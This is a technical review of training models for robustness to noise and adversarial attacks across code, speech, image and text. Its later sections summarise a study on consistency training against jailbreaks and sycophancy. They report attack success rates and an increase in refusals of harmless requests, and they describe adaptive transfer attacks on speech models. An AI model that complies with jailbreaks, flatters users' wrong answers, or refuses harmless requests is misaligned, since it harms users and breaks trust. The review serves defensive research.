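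Cutting the learning rate to a tenth preserved clean accuracy and gave gains of 5 to 8 points on SST-2. Models that were already fairly robust did not improve. Tao and colleagues conclude that developers should add noise during training instead of afterwards. However, their more successful experiment with 15 sets of further training also started from pretrained models, so the training method or its settings may have caused the collapse, rather than the timing.

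### Code models and the missing control

In experiments on models that write computer programs, ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the apparent benefit. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, worked with five models of one to seven billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision. They fine-tuned each on about 30,000 programming tasks and added nine kinds of noise to the task descriptions:

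- **Character noise:** typos, swapped letters and changed capitalisation.
- **Word noise:** added synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings.
- **Sentence noise:** back-translation and changes to the past or future tense.

The table gives the average share of 161 Python problems from the HumanEval test that the models solved at the first attempt.

| Fine-tuning | Clean prompts (%) | Noisy prompts (%) |
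|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Clean tasks | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Noisy tasks | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Noisy fine-tuning raised accuracy on noisy prompts by 20.6 points, but clean fine-tuning (the middle row) raised it by 20.1. The noise therefore added only half a point, less than one problem out of 161.

Liu and colleagues emphasise relative degradation, the share of a model's clean score that it loses on noisy prompts. It averaged 12.8% after clean tuning and 8.2% after noisy tuning. This measure can overstate the benefit of noisy tuning, because a model can also lower its relative degradation by getting worse on clean prompts. The average gap between clean and noisy scores narrowed from 4.6 points to 3.1, and two-thirds of that change came from the lower clean score.

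The effect also varied between models, which the average does not show. On noisy prompts, noise training helped the standard-precision version of CodeLlama-7B (29.3% against 25.4%) but hurt DeepSeek-Coder (42.4% against 45.2%).

The original models' scores of only 6.2% may partly reflect a problem specific to code. Romanou and colleagues found that models sometimes copied broken words from a prompt into their programs. For example, a model given a prompt with split words wrote "numbe r" as a variable name, so the program could not run even though its logic was otherwise sound.

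For StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on one level of noise helped with another:

| Test prompts | Clean tuning (%) | Character noise (%) | Word noise (%) | Sentence noise (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character noise | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word noise | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
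| Sentence noise | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Compared with clean tuning, training on character noise raised the score on character noise by 1.3 points but lowered it by 3.2 on word noise and 2.3 on sentence noise. The score on clean prompts also fell by 3.4 points, so the model had probably become worse at programming in general rather than more sensitive to unfamiliar noise. Training on all three levels of noise raised the score on character noise by 2.3 points and had little effect on the other scores.

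The main design left out some useful cross-tests. The researchers tested models trained on a single type of noise, such as swapped letters, only on clean prompts and on noise at the same level. They did not test models trained on mixtures against each of the nine types separately. The table above covers only one small model, so the pattern may differ for other models.

Liu and colleagues tested different shares of noisy examples and recommended 50% to 70%. Higher shares sometimes improved robustness further but reduced accuracy on clean prompts by more.

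### Cleaning the prompt first

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and remove the noise from its input. In self-denoising, the language model corrects the errors in the prompt and then answers the corrected version. It can repeat the correction several times.

Alajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues, who compared ways of handling character and word noise in classification tasks. Repeated self-denoising worked better than combining several answers or training the model to give clean and noisy prompts similar internal representations. The study did not directly compare self-denoising with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts.

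Whether noise training or correcting the input first works better may depend on the task. In the Czech translation experiment by Náplava and colleagues, noise training helped more than running a grammar corrector first. Tao and colleagues expect spelling correction to help most in search systems that use sentence embeddings, because these embeddings tolerate missing words fairly well but not wrong characters.

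Self-denoising requires extra computation for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning adds none after training. A correction step can also introduce mistakes, such as changing an unusual name to a common word.

### Speech against unfamiliar background sounds

Speech researchers have tested unseen noise more directly, by training with some background sounds and testing with others. They describe the loudness of noise with the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

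signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal.

In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on about 60 hours each of Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages. For noise training, they mixed the recordings with background sounds from 24 classes, then tested the models with sounds from eight other classes. They also tried SpecAugment, which hides random time and frequency bands of the recording but adds no sounds.

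The measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a model gets three words of a ten-word sentence wrong, misses one and adds two, its error rate is 60%. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. The table shows the results in heavy noise.

| Whisper model | Javanese, clean training (%) | Javanese, SpecAugment (%) | Javanese, noise training (%) | Sundanese, clean training (%) | Sundanese, SpecAugment (%) | Sundanese, noise training (%) |
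|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 133.5 | 133.6 | 106.5 | 413.6 | 274.3 | 201.8 |
| Medium | 225.4 | 140.1 | 111.9 | 199.1 | 165.4 | 56.2 |
| Large-v3 | 100.8 | 88.5 | 115.0 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 41.4 |
| Large-v3-Turbo | 134.2 | 140.8 | 153.7 | 160.4 | 124.2 | 65.4 |

Noise training improved all four Sundanese models, three of them by enough to matter in practice. It cut large-v3's error rate from 79.9% to 41.4%. SpecAugment, which adds no background sounds, achieved about a third of that gain.

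The Javanese results are much weaker. Noise training increased errors for the two largest models, although Pranida and colleagues describe the gains from noise training and SpecAugment as consistent. In heavy noise, the error rate stayed above 100% for all four models, so none produced a usable transcript. On clean recordings, noise training slightly increased errors for every model in both languages.

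These tests do use unseen sounds, although some may resemble those in training. The researchers did not report results on the 24 training classes, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gain the models retained on the new classes.

### Learning from the clean recording

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EchoDistill*, used a more elaborate method for audio language models, which answer written questions about recordings. Like the image method of Alexis and colleagues, it starts with two copies of the same model. Training works as follows:

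1. The student receives a noisy recording and generates several answers.
2. The teacher, a copy that never changes, receives the clean recording and calculates its own probabilities for each token of the student's answers.
3. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student gets a reward for correct answers, with a bonus if its probabilities closely match the teacher's.

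The difference between the two copies is

D = mean over answer tokens of KL[teacher with clean audio ‖ student with noisy audio]

and the bonus is proportional to exp(−D). If D is 0.2, the bonus is 82% of its maximum, and if D is 2, it is 14%. Wrong answers get no bonus, however closely the two copies agree. This guards against rewarding a model for being consistently wrong.

Luo and colleagues tested three models on questions about music, speech and other sounds at −10 dB. Average accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.4%. About 60% of the total gain came from one of the nine combinations of model and subject, Qwen2.5-Omni on other sounds, where accuracy rose from 58.2% to 66.8%. The average gain in the remaining eight was only 0.7 points. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on clean audio also rose by one point.

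The method also improved accuracy with background noises that were not in the training data. The gains did not reliably extend to non-additive distortions, which alter the recording itself instead of adding another sound to it.

Accuracy on these questions is an imperfect measure of how well a model uses noisy audio. Replacing the correct recording with silence or unrelated audio lowered accuracy by only 3.1 to 6.4 points. The model could evidently answer many of the questions from their wording alone.

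### Transfer across noise, strength, task and model

The table shows how far the benefits extended beyond the training conditions. Each pair of figures gives the result without noise training, then with it. The baseline is clean fine-tuning except in the first row, where the baseline models had no further training.

| What changed | Study | Training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise type | Tao and colleagues | Word noise to character noise, language models | Divergence 0.30 → 0.17 |
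| | Tao and colleagues | Character noise to word noise, embedding model | No benefit |
| | Liu and colleagues | Character noise to word noise, StarCoderBase-1B | Problems solved 18.4% → 15.2% |
| | Pranida and colleagues | 24 sound classes to eight others, Sundanese Large-v3 | Word errors 79.9% → 41.4% |
| Noise strength | Pranida and colleagues | The same Sundanese model in light noise | Word errors 6.6% → 5.9% |
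| | Alajrami and colleagues | Noise in all training instructions but a quarter of test instructions, Llama-70B | MMLU accuracy 76.7% → 77.3% |
| Task | Alajrami and colleagues | General instructions to MMLU, Llama-70B | Accuracy 71.4% → 72.8% |
| Model | Alajrami and colleagues | The same training and test, Qwen-72B | Accuracy 80.5% → 80.6% |
| | Tao and colleagues | SST-2 with 20% character noise, Qwen-7B | Accuracy 71% → 77% |
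| | Tao and colleagues | The same test, Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy 71% → 68% |

The results on noise strength do not show whether a model can handle stronger noise than it was trained on. Pranida and colleagues trained on several noise levels, and Alajrami and colleagues reduced the share of noisy instructions but not the amount of noise in each one.

Transfer to a new task looks more promising than transfer to a new type of noise, but Llama-70B's result on MMLU used noise the model had already seen in training. A stricter, leave-one-out test would fine-tune a model on five of Alajrami and colleagues' six noise types and test it on the sixth. It would also need a comparison model with the same amount of fine-tuning on clean data, because the code results show how easily gains from ordinary training can be mistaken for robustness to noise.

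## Adversarial attacks on augmented models

Unlike typos and background sounds, adversarial attacks target a particular model. A model that has learned to handle random noise may therefore still fail on an input that someone found by searching for ways to fool it.

### Why random copies give no guarantee

Augmentation lowers the average loss over randomly altered copies of each input, while adversarial training aims to lower the worst-case loss over a set of allowed changes. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls this set the threat model. Adversarial training attacks the current model at every step and trains on the altered inputs it finds, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes.

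Random augmentation may never produce an alteration that fools the network. If one in a million of the allowed alterations of an image does so, training for 200 epochs with two altered copies per epoch samples 400 alterations and has about a 0.04% chance of including one. An attacker with access to the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss, can use it to search for such an alteration instead of sampling at random.

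The gradient also shows why searched-for noise does so much more harm than random noise. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, a study of speech recognition, use the standard approximation for small changes. If g is the gradient and each input value may change by at most ε, then

worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + ε × Σ |gᵢ|

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is only ε × √(Σ gᵢ²). If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image matter equally, the worst change has about 55 (√3,072) times the effect of a typical random one. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388.

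Adversarial training gives no general guarantee either. It lowers the worst-case loss over a chosen set of changes to the input, but the worst-case loss can be much higher if an attacker can use changes outside that set.

### The worst of ten rotations and shifts

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) modifies AugMix by searching for the blending weights that raise the network's loss most, instead of drawing them at random. It still picks the operations and their strengths at random. Training then lowers the average loss on the original and the blended image, plus a consistency loss like AugMix's.

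They tested ResNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 with a simple attack that tries ten random rotations and shifts of each image and keeps the worst:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 30.3 |
| AugMix | 96.3 | 54.3 |
| AugMax | 96.4 | 63.2 |

AugMix helped a great deal, but its training already includes rotations and shifts. The attack is also weak, since it makes only ten random attempts and uses no gradients. Even so, AugMix's accuracy fell by 42 points. A network that classified each attempt correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, would classify all ten correctly only 54% of the time.

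AugMax's lead over AugMix comes partly from its search and partly from a normalisation layer that Wang and colleagues added to handle original and altered images separately. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet trained with AugMax and this layer was 1.7 points more accurate than one trained with ordinary AugMix, but only 0.9 points more accurate when both used the layer. On ImageNet-C, AugMax with the layer lowered a ResNet-18's mCE to 82.6%, from 83.1% with AugMix.

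### Gradient-based attacks on AugMix

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a much harder test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They attacked ResNet-50s with 200 gradient steps per image, trying to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Two of their attacks are standard in research. L∞ limits the change to each pixel value, and L2 limits the overall size of the change. Six more served as unforeseen attacks. One limits the sum of all pixel changes, and the others optimise warping, compression artefacts, fog, snow or textured Gabor noise.

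Kang and colleagues show that randomly drawn versions of their new attacks, which include simulated snow, barely affect a classifier, whereas optimised versions cause confident mistakes. The optimised snow is lighter than the random snow. Good accuracy on the random snow in ImageNet-C is therefore little evidence of accuracy on snow that an attacker has placed deliberately.

Their score for an attack A compares the model with networks trained against that same attack:

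score(A) = 100 × [sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths] / [sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training at those strengths]

If the model's six accuracies add up to 36 and the best accuracies add up to 360, its score is 10, but its average accuracy is 6%. A model's average accuracy under attack is always lower than its score because the best accuracies are below 100%.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | L∞ score | L2 score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
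|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full ImageNet** | | | | |
| Standard | 94.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 94.6 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 95.1 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 23.2 |
| **100 ImageNet classes** | | | | |
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial, weak L∞ | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| Adversarial, strong L2 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

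All the tests used the same 100 classes, but the first four networks had trained on all 1,000, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

AugMix raised the mean score on the unforeseen attacks by ten points, more than any other augmentation tested, without training on noise or attacks. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised that network's score by only 5.6 points.

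The AugMix network's accuracy against the L∞ attack still averaged below 6.1% over strengths from 1 to 32 brightness levels (out of 255). Its score on the compression attack was 1.8, the same as without AugMix. AugMix helped most against the attack that limits the sum of pixel changes, raising the score from 20.1 to 34.3, and against warping, raising it from 24.9 to 38.8.

Adversarial training worked much better, even on attacks not used in training, but it can overfit to one attack. When Kang and colleagues raised the strength of L∞ training from 4 to 32 brightness levels, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mean score on the unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

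### Hardening AugMix against wave patterns

Developers who know which attack to expect can add something similar to the augmentation. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* does this for attacks that add a single wave pattern to every test image. It adds random waves to AugMix's operations, trains Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, and tests them on waves of every frequency and direction that an image of this size allows. The mean error below corresponds to a random wave, and the worst error to an attacker who picks the most damaging one.

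| Wave strength | Standard, mean / worst error (%) | AugMix, mean / worst error (%) | AugMix with waves, mean / worst error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 / 83 | 12 / 38 | 6 / 8 |
| 2 | 46 / 88 | 28 / 83 | 9 / 15 |
| 3 | 60 / 90 | 42 / 89 | 13 / 27 |
| 4 | 68 / 90 | 53 / 90 | 19 / 44 |

At strength 2, a wave typically changes a pixel by about 6% of the brightness range. AugMix cut the mean error at that strength from 46% to 28%, but an attacker who chose the worst wave could still cause 83% error, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

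With waves in training, the worst error at strength 2 fell to 15%. The test waves were shifted relative to those in training, and strengths 3 and 4 were beyond the training range, so the network had not simply memorised the test patterns. The attack family has at most 544 combinations of frequency and direction, few enough to check exhaustively, so a better search among those waves could not have raised the reported error.

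Adding the waves barely changed clean error, which was 5.2% against 5.1% for AugMix, and it reduced CIFAR-10-C error from 10.9% to 9.9%, although accuracy on contrast and impulse noise fell. The study leaves open whether the protection extends to other attacks that apply one pattern to every image. It did not test attacks that compute a separate change for each image, which can search many more possible changes.

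### What adversarial training does for corruptions

Training against attacks might be expected to make blur and fog easy by comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues included an adversarially trained baseline in their AugMix experiments, and it barely improved the error on corrupted images. These are averages over four types of network:

| Training | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | Difference (points) | CIFAR-10-P flip probability (%) |
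|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 27.2 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |

Adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to corruption, cutting the gap between clean and corrupted error by more than half. But it also more than tripled clean error, which offset nearly all of the benefit. Similarly, RMS calibration error fell from 23.0% to 11.9% on corrupted images but rose from 5.7% to 11.0% on clean ones.

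Wang and colleagues found something similar with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They also tried several ways of combining random augmentation with a worst-case search:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| AugMix | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| Adversarial | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| AugMix and adversarial images | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| AugMix with worst-case operation strengths | 72.4 | 56.9 |
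| AugMix with worst-case strengths, warps and blending weights | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| AugMax (worst-case blending weights only) | 78.5 | 64.0 |

AugMix worked worse as the adversarial search controlled more of it, except when the search controlled only the blending weights. One plausible reason is that a blend of mild copies remains recognisable whatever its weights, while an image altered by the most damaging rotation or warp may not. Adversarial training took about seven times as long as AugMax per pass through ImageNet.

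The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the training attack. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the weakest L∞ training lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, yet its mean score on unforeseen attacks was higher than AugMix's. Weak adversarial training might therefore also do better on corruptions than the baseline of Hendrycks and colleagues. L2 training helped substantially against every unforeseen attack except fog, which noise-trained networks also struggle with in ordinary corruption tests.

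Strong robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy. Nafez and colleagues cite about 87.8% clean accuracy for the best standard ImageNet models. The best robust models reach about 77.0% on clean images and 57.7% under attack.

### Word substitutions

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) lists three kinds of defence for text: data augmentation (including back-translation), adversarial training and consistency methods. Adversarial training for text usually alters the numbers that represent words inside the model, because these can be changed by small amounts.

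Back-translation covers only a small part of what a word-substitution attacker can try. If six words in a review each have four usable synonyms, the attacker can choose among 5⁶ = 15,625 versions, including the original. Cegin and colleagues typically got two or three distinct back-translations per text. Training on those may teach a classifier something about paraphrases in general, but the method doesn't search for the substitutions that still fool it.

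Tests of such defences also need to distinguish fixed attacks from adaptive ones. A fixed attack reuses texts that fooled the original model, while an adaptive attack searches for new ones using the defended model. Einolghozati and colleagues used a fixed attack in their dialogue experiment, keeping paraphrases that had changed the original network's prediction. Some of the improvement they measured could therefore come simply from the retrained network making different mistakes. A new search might find paraphrases that fool it just as often.

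Li and colleagues target the worst case in the output instead of the input. Their method divides a generated summary into segments and penalises those whose meaning changes most when the prompt changes. A summary that is nearly identical overall but has one wrong number therefore incurs a substantial penalty. Li and colleagues report better robustness to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases than with penalties on the whole output. The training alterations come from a set of ordinary text changes, so the method does not minimise the loss over all possible prompts.

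### Consistency training for language models

Misleading text in a prompt can also change how a language model responds. The model may agree with a user's wrong answer, which researchers call sycophancy, or a jailbreak may get it to comply with a harmful request that it would refuse if asked directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both as failures of consistency. The model should give the same answer to a clean prompt and to a wrapped prompt, which is the clean prompt with misleading text added.

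The training targets come from the model itself. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the initial model answers the clean prompt, and further training teaches it to give that answer y to the wrapped prompt:

BCT loss = −Σ ln p_θ(next token of y | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations a instead of its answers:

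ACT loss = mean over layers and positions of ‖a_θ(wrapped) − a_initial(clean)‖²

ACT uses only the positions in the closing text that both prompts share. Both methods resemble UDA's consistency loss, with the clean prompt in the role of the original text. They also copy any bad behaviour in the clean answer. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

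They compared these methods with fine-tuning on answers from older models and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains a model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped prompt. For sycophancy, they trained on questions from three datasets and tested on MMLU questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. "Resisted" is the share of cases where the model avoided that suggestion.

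| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resisted (%) | Gemma 3 27B, ordinary MMLU (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Older model's answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |

BCT and ACT improved Gemma by about 12 points, but Gemini had less room to improve. Training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered its performance on ordinary questions by 24 points, which supports using the model's own answers. The test used new questions but the same kind of misleading cue as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the models resist other forms of social pressure.

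The jailbreak tests used new sets of harmful requests. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest measure how often an attack succeeds, so lower is better. XSTest and WildJailbreak measure how often the model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks (%) | WildGuardTest attacks (%) | XSTest answered (%) | WildJailbreak answered (%) |
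|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT blocked nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but Gemini also refused many more harmless requests. Gemini may therefore seem more robust partly because it is more likely to refuse anything suspicious. The trade-off was milder for Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so small differences mean little.

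Irpan and colleagues report one combined figure for attack types seen and unseen in training, so readers cannot work out how much of the gain carried over to unseen types. They also do not report attacks that adapted to the trained model. BCT minimises an average loss over the wrappers that the researchers supplied, so a determined attacker could succeed more than 2.9% of the time. Even at 2.9%, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success, though real attempts on the same request are unlikely to be independent.

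### Adaptive attacks and ordinary noise in speech

Speech experiments by Nafez and colleagues show how much it can matter whether an attack is fixed or adaptive. Many organisations fine-tune a public speech model and keep the result private. An attacker can still compute damaging noise on the public model and use it against the private one. The noise in these tests had about 1/500 of the power of the speech.

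Nafez and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which attacks the model being trained, with fine-tuning on noise that damages the public model, which takes less compute. Their full method, TransferBreaker, mixes that noise with noise computed from both models and keeps the private model's internal features for noisy speech close to the public model's features for clean speech. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and uses it to train a stand-in for the private model on other data. The table gives word error rates averaged over three models in Polish and Portuguese.

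| Fine-tuning | Clean speech (%) | Attack from the public model (%) | Attack from a stand-in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 91.4 | not reported |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Noise from the public model only | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Training on noise from the public model is the best of the three defences against attacks from that model, but the worst against attacks from the stand-in. For small changes, it makes the private model less sensitive only in the direction that hurts the public model most, and an attacker with a good stand-in can find other directions. TransferBreaker did better, but an adaptive attacker still caused errors in more than 40% of words.

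Nafez and colleagues also tested TransferBreaker on ordinary disturbances, using background chatter at 15 dB and heavy phone compression. These are average word error rates for the three Polish models:

| Fine-tuning | Clean (%) | Chatter (%) | Compression (%) | Attack from the public model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2 | 17.0 | 22.3 | 85.6 |
| TransferBreaker | 13.2 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |

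The chatter had about 16 times the power of the adversarial noise, yet it raised the ordinary models' error by only 7 points, against 75 for the attack. TransferBreaker lowered error by 64 points under attack, 3 points under compression and 1 point with chatter, so only about 5% of its gain under attack carried over to compression and 2% to chatter. As with adversarially trained image networks, noise raised error by less, but error on clean audio was higher, which offset much of the benefit. Whisper-Medium, one of the three models, had a slightly higher error with chatter after TransferBreaker than after ordinary fine-tuning (13.2% against 12.9%).
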